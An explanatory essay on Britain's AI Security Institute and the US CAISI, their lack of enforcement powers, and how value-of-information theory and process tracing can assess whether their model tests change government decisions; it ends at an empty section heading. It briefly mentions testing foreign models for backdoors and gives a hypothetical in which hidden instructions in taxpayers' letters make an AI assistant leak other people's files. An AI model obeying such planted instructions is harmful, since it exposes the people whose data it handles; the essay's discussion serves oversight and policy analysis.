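# What AI safety institutes tell governments about frontier AI, and what that information is worth

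## What the institutes are and what is claimed for them

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Both date from November 2023. They are not regulators and cannot block a release, fine anyone or compel a company to hand over a model. They offer officials information, and the case for having them depends largely on its value.

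### The British institute

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the British government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million in funding. That November, around the time of the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, ministers made the team permanent and named it the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, spoke at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

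The AI Security Institute (AISI) was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until 22 July 2026, and its website still lists it there. On that date the government broke up the department and, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister and coordinates the others. AISI says it has over 100 technical staff. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it an additional £120 million in October but did not specify the period the money would cover.

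### The American center

The US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 and put it under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards but does not regulate. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Most of the work the institute published after the first renaming carries the acronym CAISI.

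The US center is small. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and in June 2026 it still had no statute of its own. That month a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give it one and authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal and conceded that nobody could yet say how much the center's work would cost. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put the center's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, which would make the British budget roughly $80 million.

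CAISI is still formally part of the Commerce Department but has been drifting towards the White House. Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move there and answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. Two former officials told the Associated Press much the same about informal reporting lines. The center also had no permanent head in November 2026 and, by the same account, had stopped publishing its research. However, it still releases guidance on methods, and later that month NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on a draft from the center. Congress had instead been asking about the missing reports on how particular AI systems perform.

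### No power to compel

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set limits on AISI's role. The department wrote that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Its access to models depended on a pledge leading companies had made to the prime minister to give the Taskforce priority access, and the department said it would seek the same for the institute.

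CAISI also sees unreleased American models by agreement with their developers, beginning with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. For a time, President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to share test results with the US government. It did so under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president some power over industry for national defence. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) recounts that President Trump revoked the order soon after he returned to office.

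### How they test a model

Evaluators test a model by giving it questions or tasks under controlled conditions and scoring what it does. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets evaluators compare models. In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests a model before its public release, which requires the developer's consent. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and test the model without permission, and it cannot be recalled.

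*Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, describes three methods that the institute combines. Automated benchmarks give a quick assessment of a model by asking it hundreds of questions. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work through realistic scenarios with the model and try to get it to produce something dangerous. In uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task with AI's help, and researchers measure how much the AI improves their performance. AISI evaluated 16 models this way in its first year.

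None of this work gives a model a pass or a fail. Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI never endorses a model as safe and that it withholds some results because they are sensitive. Evaluators can also underestimate a system, as the department acknowledged at the institute's founding. A model that fails a task may succeed once somebody finds a better prompt or gives it better tools. So a test that shows a dangerous ability is stronger evidence than a test that fails to find one.

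### The argument from surprise

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary in 2023, called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment". Her department gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from progress in frontier AI.

The slogan reflected the department's conclusion that the state needed its own testers, who could also serve as an early warning system. Most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some questions, above all about weapons, require secret knowledge that only governments hold. And a government that does not understand a technology will regulate it badly or too late. The department wanted the government to understand the technology before deciding what to do about it, and in 2023 it expected the findings to inform a regulatory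 framework that was still taking shape.

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) had set out a version of this idea two years earlier, in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They traced many of the policy problems around AI to governments' lack of detailed and timely information, and proposed that governments pay for systematic measurement of what AI systems can do and how they affect society. They thought governments should play a central part in setting up this monitoring, but could contract out other parts of it to research institutions. Otherwise, they argued, private interests would exploit the lack of measurement to deploy harmful technology, and governments would have no tools to respond. Their proposal was broader than what Britain built and included, for instance, counting research publications by country to see who was ahead. Jess Whittlestone was then a researcher at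 Cambridge, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models AISI now tests.

Such monitoring should produce situational awareness, a term from aviation. The engineer Mica Endsley, whose definition became the standard one, divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts of a situation, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot can read every instrument correctly and still misjudge what the readings mean or what will happen next.

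One of AISI's findings shows how the levels apply to a government. The institute tested hacking skill and found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models (those whose developers keep the parameters and sell access) released four to seven months earlier. Knowing this is perception. Understanding means working out the consequence for the country. When a closed model shows a new skill at breaking into computers, its developer can watch for abuse and cut off abusers, but within about half a year the same skill may be free to download, so hospitals and power companies have roughly that long to repair their systems. Projection means estimating how long they will have next time. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, so it seems to be shrinking.

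The levels also differ in how much a testing institute can establish on its own. An institute can take the measurement in a laboratory, but what the measurement means depends on how fast a hospital can patch its computers, which the institute can't learn by testing a model. The projection is the least reliable, because here it rests on two overlapping ranges from a single field.

### What the defence consists of

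Defenders of institutes without powers make three separate claims for them, and a body could deliver on one and fail on the others.

The claim closest to the founding argument is that they give governments an independent technical understanding of the models. An official who has only the developer's safety report has only the seller's account. In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Marta Granados Hernández writes that AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and found major safety gaps in every leading one. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, by this account, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before the release. If so, the testing was useful. But it was a company that acted on it, and the article leaves open whether OpenAI's own staff or a private evaluator would have found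 the same holes. (Granados Hernández holds a policy fellowship from Google, another company whose models AISI tests.)

The institutes also bring AI researchers into government. Ian Hogarth recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the department had one AI researcher when he arrived to chair the Taskforce in June 2023. Within a year the institute had more than 30. Such staff can be useful even when no test result is at stake, because they can tell a minister which of a company's statements to believe and, if they stay, will be there when a crisis starts.

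In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until the state appointed inspectors in 1833, at first only four. This historical parallel supports the need for expertise but is awkward for AISI, which, unlike the factory inspectors, has no law to enforce.

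The remaining claim is that an institute gives technical people a channel for warning those in power. In Britain this channel has been direct. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records that Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026. In November AISI's two directors used a more public route, the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) by de Zoete and Burnikell. CAISI's new closeness to the White House could make the American channel more direct too. Some observers told the Associated Press that it might bring the center prominence and money, while critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry. Both could happen, because the direct contact that lets an institute warn officials makes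 it just as easy for them to give it instructions.

### The case against advice without power

AISI's founding paper doesn't require anyone to respond to the institute's findings or act on them, so a minister can read a warning and do nothing. Granados Hernández, who admires AISI, concedes that it cannot impose decisions on governments or companies. An institute that is ignored may even do harm if its existence makes a government appear to be managing the risks of AI.

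The other weak point is that access is voluntary. A company can withdraw it, and has most reason to do so when a model is alarming or a launch is urgent. AISI already had to do without some new models in September 2026. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, treats mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles as a minimum, together with protection for whistleblowers. Without these measures, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. The paper also calls for governments to track capabilities closely, but it cautions that the methods are still poor, because work on modelling the threats from AI is at an early stage and benchmarks often miss important capabilities. Mandatory reporting would not fix these problems, which also affect an institute's own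 tests.

Supporters of voluntary testing reply that companies have their own reasons to cooperate. Brookings, which argues for a voluntary testing body, cites NIST's work on facial recognition. Since 2017, developers have chosen to submit their algorithms to NIST, which has ranked them by accuracy so that buyers can compare them. But developers submit to a public ranking because customers read it, and that motive weakens when a government keeps the results to itself, as both institutes now often do. AISI's founders wanted a body outside regulation for a different reason. They hoped it could be a trusted intermediary, passing on information that companies had no clear way to share with government or with one another.

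AISI's own leaders thought the institute would eventually need more than persuasion. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung welcomed the government's plan to put it on a statutory footing as "a critical step towards giving us the power and independence required" for the long term. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers would give the institute binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government, in *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025), that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and she announced no new powers for the institute.

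## What information is worth to a government

An institute that can only advise makes a difference when someone with power makes a decision because of its findings. The value of its advice depends on how much it improves the outcome of that decision. Decision theorists, who study choice under uncertainty mathematically, measure this improvement with the value of information, which is the expected result of the best choice someone can make with a piece of information minus the expected result of the best choice without it. An expected result is an average over all the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is.

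### The formulas

Raiffa and Schlaifer developed the measure in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000) for sampling problems, where someone has to decide how much data is worth paying for. Ronald Howard's paper "Information Value Theory" followed in 1966.

Let *a* stand for an action that officials could take, θ for the facts they are unsure about, and *C*(*a*, θ) for what the action costs if those are the facts. Without further information, officials do best to pick the action with the lowest average cost. If they could learn the facts before choosing, they would pick the cheapest action for each case. The difference between the two averages is the expected value of perfect information:

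$$\text{EVPI} = \min_a \mathbb{E}_\theta[C(a,\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\min_a C(a,\theta)\right]$$

In the first term officials choose before they learn the truth, and in the second they choose afterwards. Many textbooks write the same formula with gains instead of costs, so they use maxima instead of minima. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) does this, and notes that the result is also the most a decision maker would pay to know the truth.

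A real test gives only a result *x*, which is evidence about the facts. Officials see *x*, revise their probabilities and then choose. *Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems* (2024), which applies the theory to measurements in buildings, calls the gain the expected value of imperfect information:

$$\text{EVII} = \min_a \mathbb{E}_\theta[C(a,\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_x\left[\min_a \mathbb{E}_\theta[C(a,\theta)\mid x]\right]$$

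*Value of Information* (2017), a guide for statisticians, explains that the gain from any test is at most the gain from perfect information. The gain is never less than zero, because somebody who uses information well can always ignore it. Both limits apply before subtracting the price of the test.

### An invented example

In this made-up example, a government must decide whether to run a defence programme that costs £100 million. It does not know whether a new AI model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. If the model can, the attack will happen and will cost the country £1 billion if it is unprepared, or £200 million if it is prepared. Officials estimate a 20% chance that the model has this capability.

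| | Model has the capability (20%) | Model lacks it (80%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the programme | 300 | 100 | 140 |
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |

Officials who can learn nothing more should run the programme, at an expected cost of 140. If they could first find out whether the model is dangerous, they would run the programme only if it was. There is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case the cost would be 300. Otherwise the cost would be zero, so the expected cost would be 60. Perfect information is therefore worth 80, the difference between the two expected costs.

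Now suppose officials have a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10% of harmless ones. It will raise an alarm 24% of the time, and two thirds of those alarms will be correct. Officials run the programme after an alarm but not after a clean result, when the chance of danger is only about 5%. On average they spend 24 on the programme and lose 32 to attacks they have prepared for and 40 to attacks the test missed. The total is 96, so the test is worth 44.

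The whole gain of 44 comes from the clean results, which let officials cancel a programme they probably don't need. Alarms add nothing to it, because officials were going to run the programme anyway. This is a problem for AISI, because clean results are the ones it can vouch for least.

### When a test is worth having

The programme costs 100 and saves 800 if the attack comes, so officials should run it whenever they put the chance of an attack above 12.5%. A test can help only if one of its possible results would move their estimate to the other side of that threshold. If the initial chance is 2%, the best plan without a test is to do nothing, at an expected cost of 20. An alarm would raise the chance to 14%, barely enough to justify the programme, and the test is worth only about 1.4. If the initial chance is below about 1.8% or above about 39%, the test is worth nothing, because officials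 would do the same whatever the result. The test is worth most, about 61, when the initial chance is 12.5% and officials have no reason to prefer either course without the test.

An accurate and alarming finding can still have little value to a government that has already made up its mind. The institutes' tests are more useful when they start from a decision that is still open. In 2026, IFP, a Washington think tank that wants a larger CAISI, published a list of questions that bear on such decisions. One is how far American developers are ahead of Chinese ones, which matters for export controls. Another is whether foreign models contain backdoors, hidden weaknesses that would make them unsafe in critical infrastructure.

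Officials also need a way to act on the information. Without a defence programme to run, the expected cost in the example is 200 with or without the test, and even perfect knowledge is worth zero. By IFP's account, Washington was in something like this position when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in 2026 with a large jump in hacking ability. Despite more than a year of warning, the government set up a task force only in the days after the release. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. IFP concludes that CAISI needs more money, but its account also suggests that the government lacked a plan for using the information. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends that governments set up a way of making these decisions in advance.

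The value of a test report also depends on when it arrives. If it comes so late that preparation can only cut the loss from 1,000 to 600, waiting for it leads to an average loss of 160: 24 for the programme, 96 from attacks on a partly prepared country and 40 from attacks that the test missed. Acting at once without the report leads to an average loss of 140. The late report is worth zero, since officials can ignore it, but if they wait for it they lose an extra 20 on average. Even a thorough evaluation can therefore do harm if officials put off a decision because of it.

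The formula also assumes that officials use the result as well as anyone could. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which studies people who take advice from AI, states this assumption and warns that real users misread advice or give it too much or too little weight. Officials who disbelieve every clean result will run the programme regardless, so the test in the example is worth nothing to them. If they believe half of the clean results, it is worth 22. London Economics' *The economic value of the Met Office* (2024), a valuation of Britain's national weather service, identifies three conditions for a forecast to do any good. The people concerned must see it, understand it and respond in a way that works, and improvements in accuracy do not necessarily help with any of these.

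### What officials would have known anyway

The 44 in the example is the value of the test to officials who have no other. If a developer has already given them an equally good one, the institute's test adds less. A second test that errs independently of the first lowers the expected cost from 96 to 80.8, a gain of only 15.2. Most of that gain comes from dangerous models that one test misses and the other catches. If the institute repeats the developer's test, with the same questions and blind spots, it adds nothing.

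An institute's added value is what its finding is worth beyond what officials would have learned from developers, private evaluators or the press. This can be far less than the value of the finding on its own. When an outside estimate agrees with an institute's, both become more credible, but the agreement also means that officials could have got the number elsewhere.

The 15.2 figure assumes that officials trust the developer's test as much as the institute's. But a developer has a motive to report that its product is safe, and if officials disregard its report entirely, the institute's test is worth the full 44. The case for a public tester is therefore strongest where developers' reports are least believable, or where a test needs secret information that companies don't have.

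Overlapping sources can make officials too confident that a model is safe. The chance that the model is dangerous is about 5% after one clean result and about 1% after two independent ones. Officials who receive the same test in two different reports may believe the chance is 1% when it is still 5%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls this mistake correlation neglect.

### False reassurance

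Even a good test, used properly, exposes the country to a new danger. In the original example, officials without a test always prepare, so an attack never costs the full 1,000. With the test, there is a 4% chance that the model is dangerous, the result is clean and the country is unprepared. Officials accept this risk because the average cost falls from 140 to 96. A government that gives the worst case more weight than the average cost does could reasonably keep the programme running. The formula can reflect this by giving extra weight to the largest losses.

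The outcome is worse when officials overrate the test. Suppose it catches 40% of dangerous models but they believe it catches 80%. They cancel the programme after every clean result, and the expected cost rises to 152, which is 12 more than with no testing. Cancelling after a clean result costs more than not testing whenever the true detection rate is below about 49%. If officials knew the true rate was 40%, they would prepare whatever the result, so the test would make no difference.

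AISI warned of this problem in its own field in July 2026, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). It said that estimates of a model's cyber risk depend on how much computing power testers let the model use. Tests that use less could underestimate the risk and so distort decisions about risk and release. A government that funds an institute only well enough to run quick tests might therefore be better off without one, unless the institute states plainly how little it means when such a test finds no danger.

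Hurricane forecasts show how much false reassurance can cost. *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) studied the 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 2005 and 2022, comparing damage in counties that had equally strong winds but different forecast errors. A forecast that put the wind 10 metres per second too low was associated with $220 million more damage in the average county, about 15% of its yearly economic output. It also added $20 million to federal recovery spending.

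Advice can also do harm by discouraging people from investigating for themselves. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models someone who receives a crude signal from an AI and can also spend effort investigating further. The person has three options, one of which is a safe default. Without the signal, the person investigates and usually chooses well. With it, the person investigates less and makes decisions worth about 18% less on average, but still comes out ahead because the effort saved outweighs the loss. When an official saves the effort and the public bears the consequences of a worse decision, the public can end up worse off. A one-line verdict from an institute could have this effect if it reached a ministry that would otherwise have asked its own questions.

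### Decisions that nobody has framed

To use the formula, officials need a list of possible actions and a probability for each state of the world. In a new field they often have neither. Suppose nobody in the example had thought of the defence programme. The government would then face an expected cost of 200 without knowing that it had a choice. If a conversation with an institute's staff led somebody to devise the programme, the expected cost would fall to 140. That gain of 60 is larger than the gain from the test, and it does not require anyone to change their estimate of the danger.

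Much of what the institutes' founders hoped for was of this kind, since a government that wants to avoid surprise is worried about things it has not yet listed. IFP says, for example, that nobody has the resources to find out whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have weaknesses an attacker could exploit. A government cannot calculate in advance what the answer is worth, because its possible responses depend on what the weaknesses are. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how much an institute should explore, though it remains a good check on claims about a particular test.

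Governments also use findings to defend decisions they have already made. If a minister has settled on a ban and then cites an evaluation as the reason for it, the evaluation did not change the choice, so its value under the formula is zero. It may still have had other effects, such as persuading a hesitant ally or getting the ban through sooner, but those should be counted as separate decisions by other people. Because governments use findings this way, official praise for an institute is weak evidence of its value, and other tests are needed to show that a finding changed a decision. The habit can also distort what officials learn. If they accept only the results that suit them, then at a 20% chance of danger a government that likes the programme will act on the alarms and ignore the clean results, and so lose the entire 44.

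### Capacity for a rare emergency

An institute might go for years without changing a major decision and still be worth its budget. The Met Office's forecasts of space weather, the bursts of solar activity that can knock out electricity grids, illustrate this. A 2019 study by Oughton and colleagues estimated that a once-a-century storm would cost Britain £15.9 billion without forecasts and £2.9 billion with current ones. London Economics used those figures, added smaller storms, and estimated that forecasts could avert an average of about £220 million in losses a year. Roughly £130 million of that average comes from the once-a-century storm, and in most years the forecasts avert no losses.

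A weather service has to be in place before a storm arrives. London Economics models the Met Office as producing nothing unless it has enough computing power and enough expert staff. A team that tests AI models similarly depends on specialists, on tests it has already built and on developers' willingness to grant access. IFP expects most of CAISI's early technical work to go into building tests that could then be used for many years. A government that disbanded the team between emergencies would lose much of that investment. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues for governments to prepare as well, with emergency protocols in case people lose control of an AI system.

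But any agency can use this argument to explain years in which it achieved nothing. Space weather forecasters can at least point to storms of known size and frequency. Nobody has comparable records for AI, so the probability of an emergency, on which the case for a standing team depends, is largely a guess. Officials could get some evidence of the team's value by rehearsing an emergency with and without the institute's staff and comparing the decisions they made.

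### Figures that anyone has published

Nobody appears to have published a monetary estimate of what AISI's or CAISI's findings are worth. The available figures are budgets. IFP puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million, which includes the $10 million that Congress appropriated and half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. It estimates that the center would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration has asked of it, or $26 million for a minimal version. IFP calls the larger sum an "exceptional return on investment" and compares it to the price of one F-35 fighter jet, but gives no figure for the return. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, also estimates the cost of an enlarged center, at $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

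When the benefit is unknown, one can ask how large it would have to be to justify the cost. RAND, the American research organisation, published a report in October 2025 on what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs. By the same logic, CAISI at $84 million a year would break even if its work lowered the yearly chance of an $8.4 billion attack by one percentage point. Both the reduction in risk and the cost of an attack are hard to establish. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviewed 27 estimates of what cybercrime costs the world, and its own estimate leaves out stolen intellectual property and harm to national security. Stanford GSB (2026) reported the economist Charles Jones's argument that even a 1% risk of catastrophe from AI would justify economically large action. That argument concerns the value of reducing the risk, and a test reduces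 it only if somebody acts on the result.

Governments have long wanted to put a value on this kind of information. In *A Value for Information*, a declassified CIA paper from the Cold War, Oldham asked whether it was worth more to know the exact number of Soviet missiles or of Soviet interceptors, and proposed a method for comparing the value of such information. The most complete valuations of public monitoring, however, are of weather monitoring.

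In a study commissioned by the Met Office, London Economics estimated that the Met Office will bring Britain £52.6 billion in benefits between 2024 and 2033 for £2.8 billion of public money, or £18.8 for every pound. This estimate compares Britain with and without Met Office forecasts, though London Economics acknowledges that having none is unrealistic. It also estimated that a "basic" Met Office with fewer and poorer services would return £9.9 per pound. On these figures, the last half a billion pounds of funding adds about £30 billion in benefits, far more per pound than the rest. More than a third of that added benefit comes from climate research, the most uncertain part of the estimate.

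The estimated value of information depends heavily on the comparison used. NZIER's *The value of MetService* (2018), a study of New Zealand's weather service, found benefits of 10 to 48 times the cost. It noted that nearly all such studies assume there would be no forecasts without the public body, and it tried to separate the gross value of weather information from the part that only the public service adds.

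London Economics estimated the Met Office's own contribution to the value of space weather forecasts, since several other countries also run forecasting centres. It credited the Met Office with 24% of the losses that forecasts avert, within a range of 12% to 44%. It found no solid evidence for this share, so it averaged three judgements: 5% for collecting data, 17% for modelling and warnings, and 50% for advising British grid operators and other users and helping them prepare. If AI testing is similar, others may be able to replace an institute's test scores more easily than its work with hospitals and power companies in its own country.

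Molina and Rudik's hurricane study is stronger evidence because it uses actual losses. They found that counties with a forecast of hurricane-force winds received $36 million more in federal money for protection before the storm than counties with a milder forecast, so the forecasts did influence spending. They estimated that better forecasts since 2007 had cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per storm, which is more than the federal government spent on all weather forecasting in 2015. The federal weather agency funded the research. They could make this estimate because hurricanes are frequent and the forecast, wind and damage are recorded each time. No comparable records exist yet for attacks with frontier AI.

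## How to show that a finding changed a decision

Under the formula for the value of information, the worth of a finding depends on what officials would have done without it, which nobody ever sees. If a ministry bans an AI model a week after an institute reports a flaw in it, the cause may have been the report, a newspaper story from the same week, or a plan that the minister had approved a month earlier.

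### Why influence is hard to prove

Health researchers face the same problem when they ask whether their work has changed policy. In *Looking both ways*, Newson, King and colleagues (2018) reviewed 144 studies that tried to find out. They note that research is usually one influence among many, and that officials tend to rely on a broad body of knowledge rather than a single study. The effects can take years to appear. There is also no control group, which would be a second government that faced the same choice without the research.

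It is harder to tell whose finding changed a decision about AI because several bodies often report the same thing at once. When a new model turns out to be good at hacking, its developer, private evaluators and journalists may all announce it in the same week as the institute.

Much of the evidence is also secret. British freedom of information law lets departments withhold papers about policymaking unless the public interest favours release, and American law has a similar exemption for internal deliberations. The people who know what happened have reasons to slant their accounts, because institutes want their budgets renewed and ministers want to appear to follow the evidence. Of the 68 studies in the review that assessed the impact of particular research, 26 questioned only the researchers who had done it.

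Most of those 68 studies start from the research and look for its effects. This keeps attention on one finding but makes it easy to give that finding too much credit. Other studies start from a decision and work back through everything that fed into it. They give a more realistic picture of how officials decide but can miss the part that one finding played. Newson and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

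### What it means to use a finding

Carol Weiss, a Harvard professor who studied how governments use research, learned early that a report can have little effect. In the 1960s she evaluated a War on Poverty programme at the US government's request, delivered three volumes and heard nothing back, according to an interview by Dale (2003), *In Conversation*.

In a 1979 paper, Weiss distinguished seven meanings of "using" research, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. Later scholars mostly work with three: instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use. The study protocol *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making* briefly defines each.

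Instrumental use means that a finding settles a decision. Suppose a tax office is deciding whether to let an AI assistant read taxpayers' letters. It asks an institute whether hidden instructions in a letter could make the assistant leak other people's files. The institute tries 100 such letters and 30 of them cause a leak, so the tax office rejects the assistant.

Weiss thought it "wildly optimistic" to expect this often, because it requires so many conditions. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. Those people must know what information they need, and the research must supply it in a form that suits their situation. The findings must be clear, well supported and comprehensible, arrive before the decision is made, and not conflict with strong political interests. She wrote that when a study did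 settle something, it was usually a narrow matter at a low level of government, and the tax office's question is of that kind.

In conceptual use, which Weiss called enlightenment, research changes how people understand a problem. Suppose an institute spends a year showing officials that free AI models can imitate a relative's voice well enough to fool most people. No single briefing leads to a decision, but officials stop asking how AI companies could prevent voice fraud and start asking how banks could, and the next fraud bill puts duties on banks. Weiss believed that most social research affects policy this way. She told Dale that research seldom leads directly to a particular law, though she knew of at least three environmental laws in Ukraine that it had produced. She also warned that mistaken generalisations spread in the same way as sound ones. This kind of influence is the hardest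 to document because it can't be traced to a particular day.

Symbolic use means citing research to support a position already held. For example, a minister might decide for diplomatic reasons to ban a foreign chatbot, ask the institute to test it, and cite the security flaws the institute finds when announcing the ban. But Weiss pointed out that research is more likely to affect the outcome when committed partisans take it up, so citing the flaws might still sway an undecided cabinet. She put cases where the content of the research hardly matters in a separate category, such as when a minister deflects criticism by saying that the institute is looking into the issue.

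### Process tracing

The tax office and the minister with the chatbot look much alike in public, since both can point to an institute's report. Political scientists use a method called process tracing to tell such cases apart. They take a causal claim about a single case, work out what the record should contain if the claim is true and what it should contain under each rival explanation, and then check. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out four standard tests, adapted from earlier work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. The tests differ in whether the evidence is necessary for the claim to hold and whether it is sufficient to establish it.

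| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | What a pass does to rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | It becomes more plausible | It becomes slightly less plausible | Weakens them slightly |
| Hoop | It survives, unconfirmed | It is eliminated | Weakens them somewhat |
| Smoking-gun | It is confirmed | It becomes somewhat less plausible | Weakens them substantially |
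| Doubly decisive | It is confirmed | It is eliminated | Eliminates them |

Collier illustrates the tests with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, Straker, dies of a savage blow to the head. The stable boy was drugged with opium hidden in a curry, and only a member of Straker's household could have arranged for curry that night. The curry is therefore a smoking gun for the claim that the plot began in the household. The main suspect, an outsider named Simpson, could not have arranged the meal, so he fails a hoop test and is eliminated. The guard dog's silence is a straw in the wind, because it suggests that the dog knew the visitor. Straker could not have struck himself so hard, which leaves the horse as the killer, and several weaker clues fit a kick. Collier notes that a single doubly decisive test is rare in social science, but that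 several tests together can have the same effect by supporting one explanation and eliminating the others.

Which test a piece of evidence falls under depends on what the investigator already knows. Straker was carrying a surgical knife. If it is extraordinary for a horse trainer to carry one, the knife proves that he meant to harm the horse. If it is only a little odd, the knife is another "straw in the wind", or weak clue. In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends newer work that treats the strength of evidence as a matter of degree and measures it with probabilities.

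Suppose an investigator starts by assuming a 50% chance that a finding changed a decision. If it did, there is a 95% chance that the institute briefed the ministry in the month before. If it did not, the chance is still 60%, because institutes brief ministries often. Proof of a briefing therefore raises the probability of influence only to 61%, while proof that there was none lowers it to 11%, which makes this roughly a hoop test. Now suppose the investigator has a 20% chance of discovering a draft rewritten to match the finding if the finding changed the decision, and a 1% chance if it did not. Discovering such a draft raises the probability of influence from 50% to 95%, but failing to discover one lowers it only to 45%, as with a smoking gun.

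Secrecy weakens the hoop test. If only 30% of briefings ever become public, an outsider who searches for one and finds nothing should lower the estimate from 50% to about 47%, not to 11%. The lack of a public record linking a finding to a decision is therefore weak evidence that there was no link.

### Records to look for

Imagine that in February a ministry drafts guidance allowing civil servants to use a foreign coding assistant. On 3 March an institute tells the ministry that the assistant often writes insecure code for login pages. On 20 March the ministry allows the assistant for everything except login pages. In the meantime newspapers have reported that the assistant sends users' data abroad, and the two countries have begun a trade dispute.

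A finding can have changed a decision only if officials learned of it before they decided, which a dated briefing can show. If the ministry had fixed its decision by 1 March, the briefing of 3 March did not cause it. Officials may learn of a result well before the institute publishes it, so the test uses the date they learned of it. Passing this test means little for an institute that briefs every week, since some briefing will precede any decision.

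A changed draft can be strong evidence (a "smoking gun") that a finding changed a decision. If the February text had no exception for login pages and a version from 5 March has one in the institute's own words, it is hard to think of another source for the exception. A later draft that only sounds more cautious is weak evidence (a "straw in the wind"), because the newspaper stories could also have made the drafters more cautious.

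A minister's citing the finding is also only weak evidence that it changed the decision, because ministers can cite findings that made no difference, as the minister with the chatbot did. If the minister doesn't mention the finding, that is little evidence that it had no effect, because the finding may be secret.

An official's account of what the ministry planned before the briefing comes closest to showing what it would have decided without the briefing. A note written at the time is better evidence than a recollection a year later, and an account is more believable if it embarrasses the official than if it flatters the institute. Even so, the note shows only that the plan changed, and other evidence is needed to show why.

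The content of the decision may show that the finding changed it. A government worried about data going abroad would have kept the assistant away from confidential files, and one fighting a trade dispute would have banned the whole product. An exception for login pages fits only the institute's finding. If no developer, private tester or journalist had reported the same weakness, this evidence and the changed draft would together come close to being doubly decisive. An investigator would have learned much less from a complete ban, because it would have fitted all three explanations.

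Collier points out in the addendum that rival explanations can also be true together. The newspaper stories may have made the ministry willing to listen to the institute, in which case the exception depended on both the stories and the institute.

A finding that influences a decision tends to have other effects too. Holmes notices that some sheep have gone lame and infers that Straker had been practising on them with the knife. The sheep play no part in Straker's death, but their lameness makes Holmes's account of it more believable. Similarly, officials who took the finding on login pages seriously might ask the institute to test the assistant again after its next update.

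### Warnings ignored and warnings that worked

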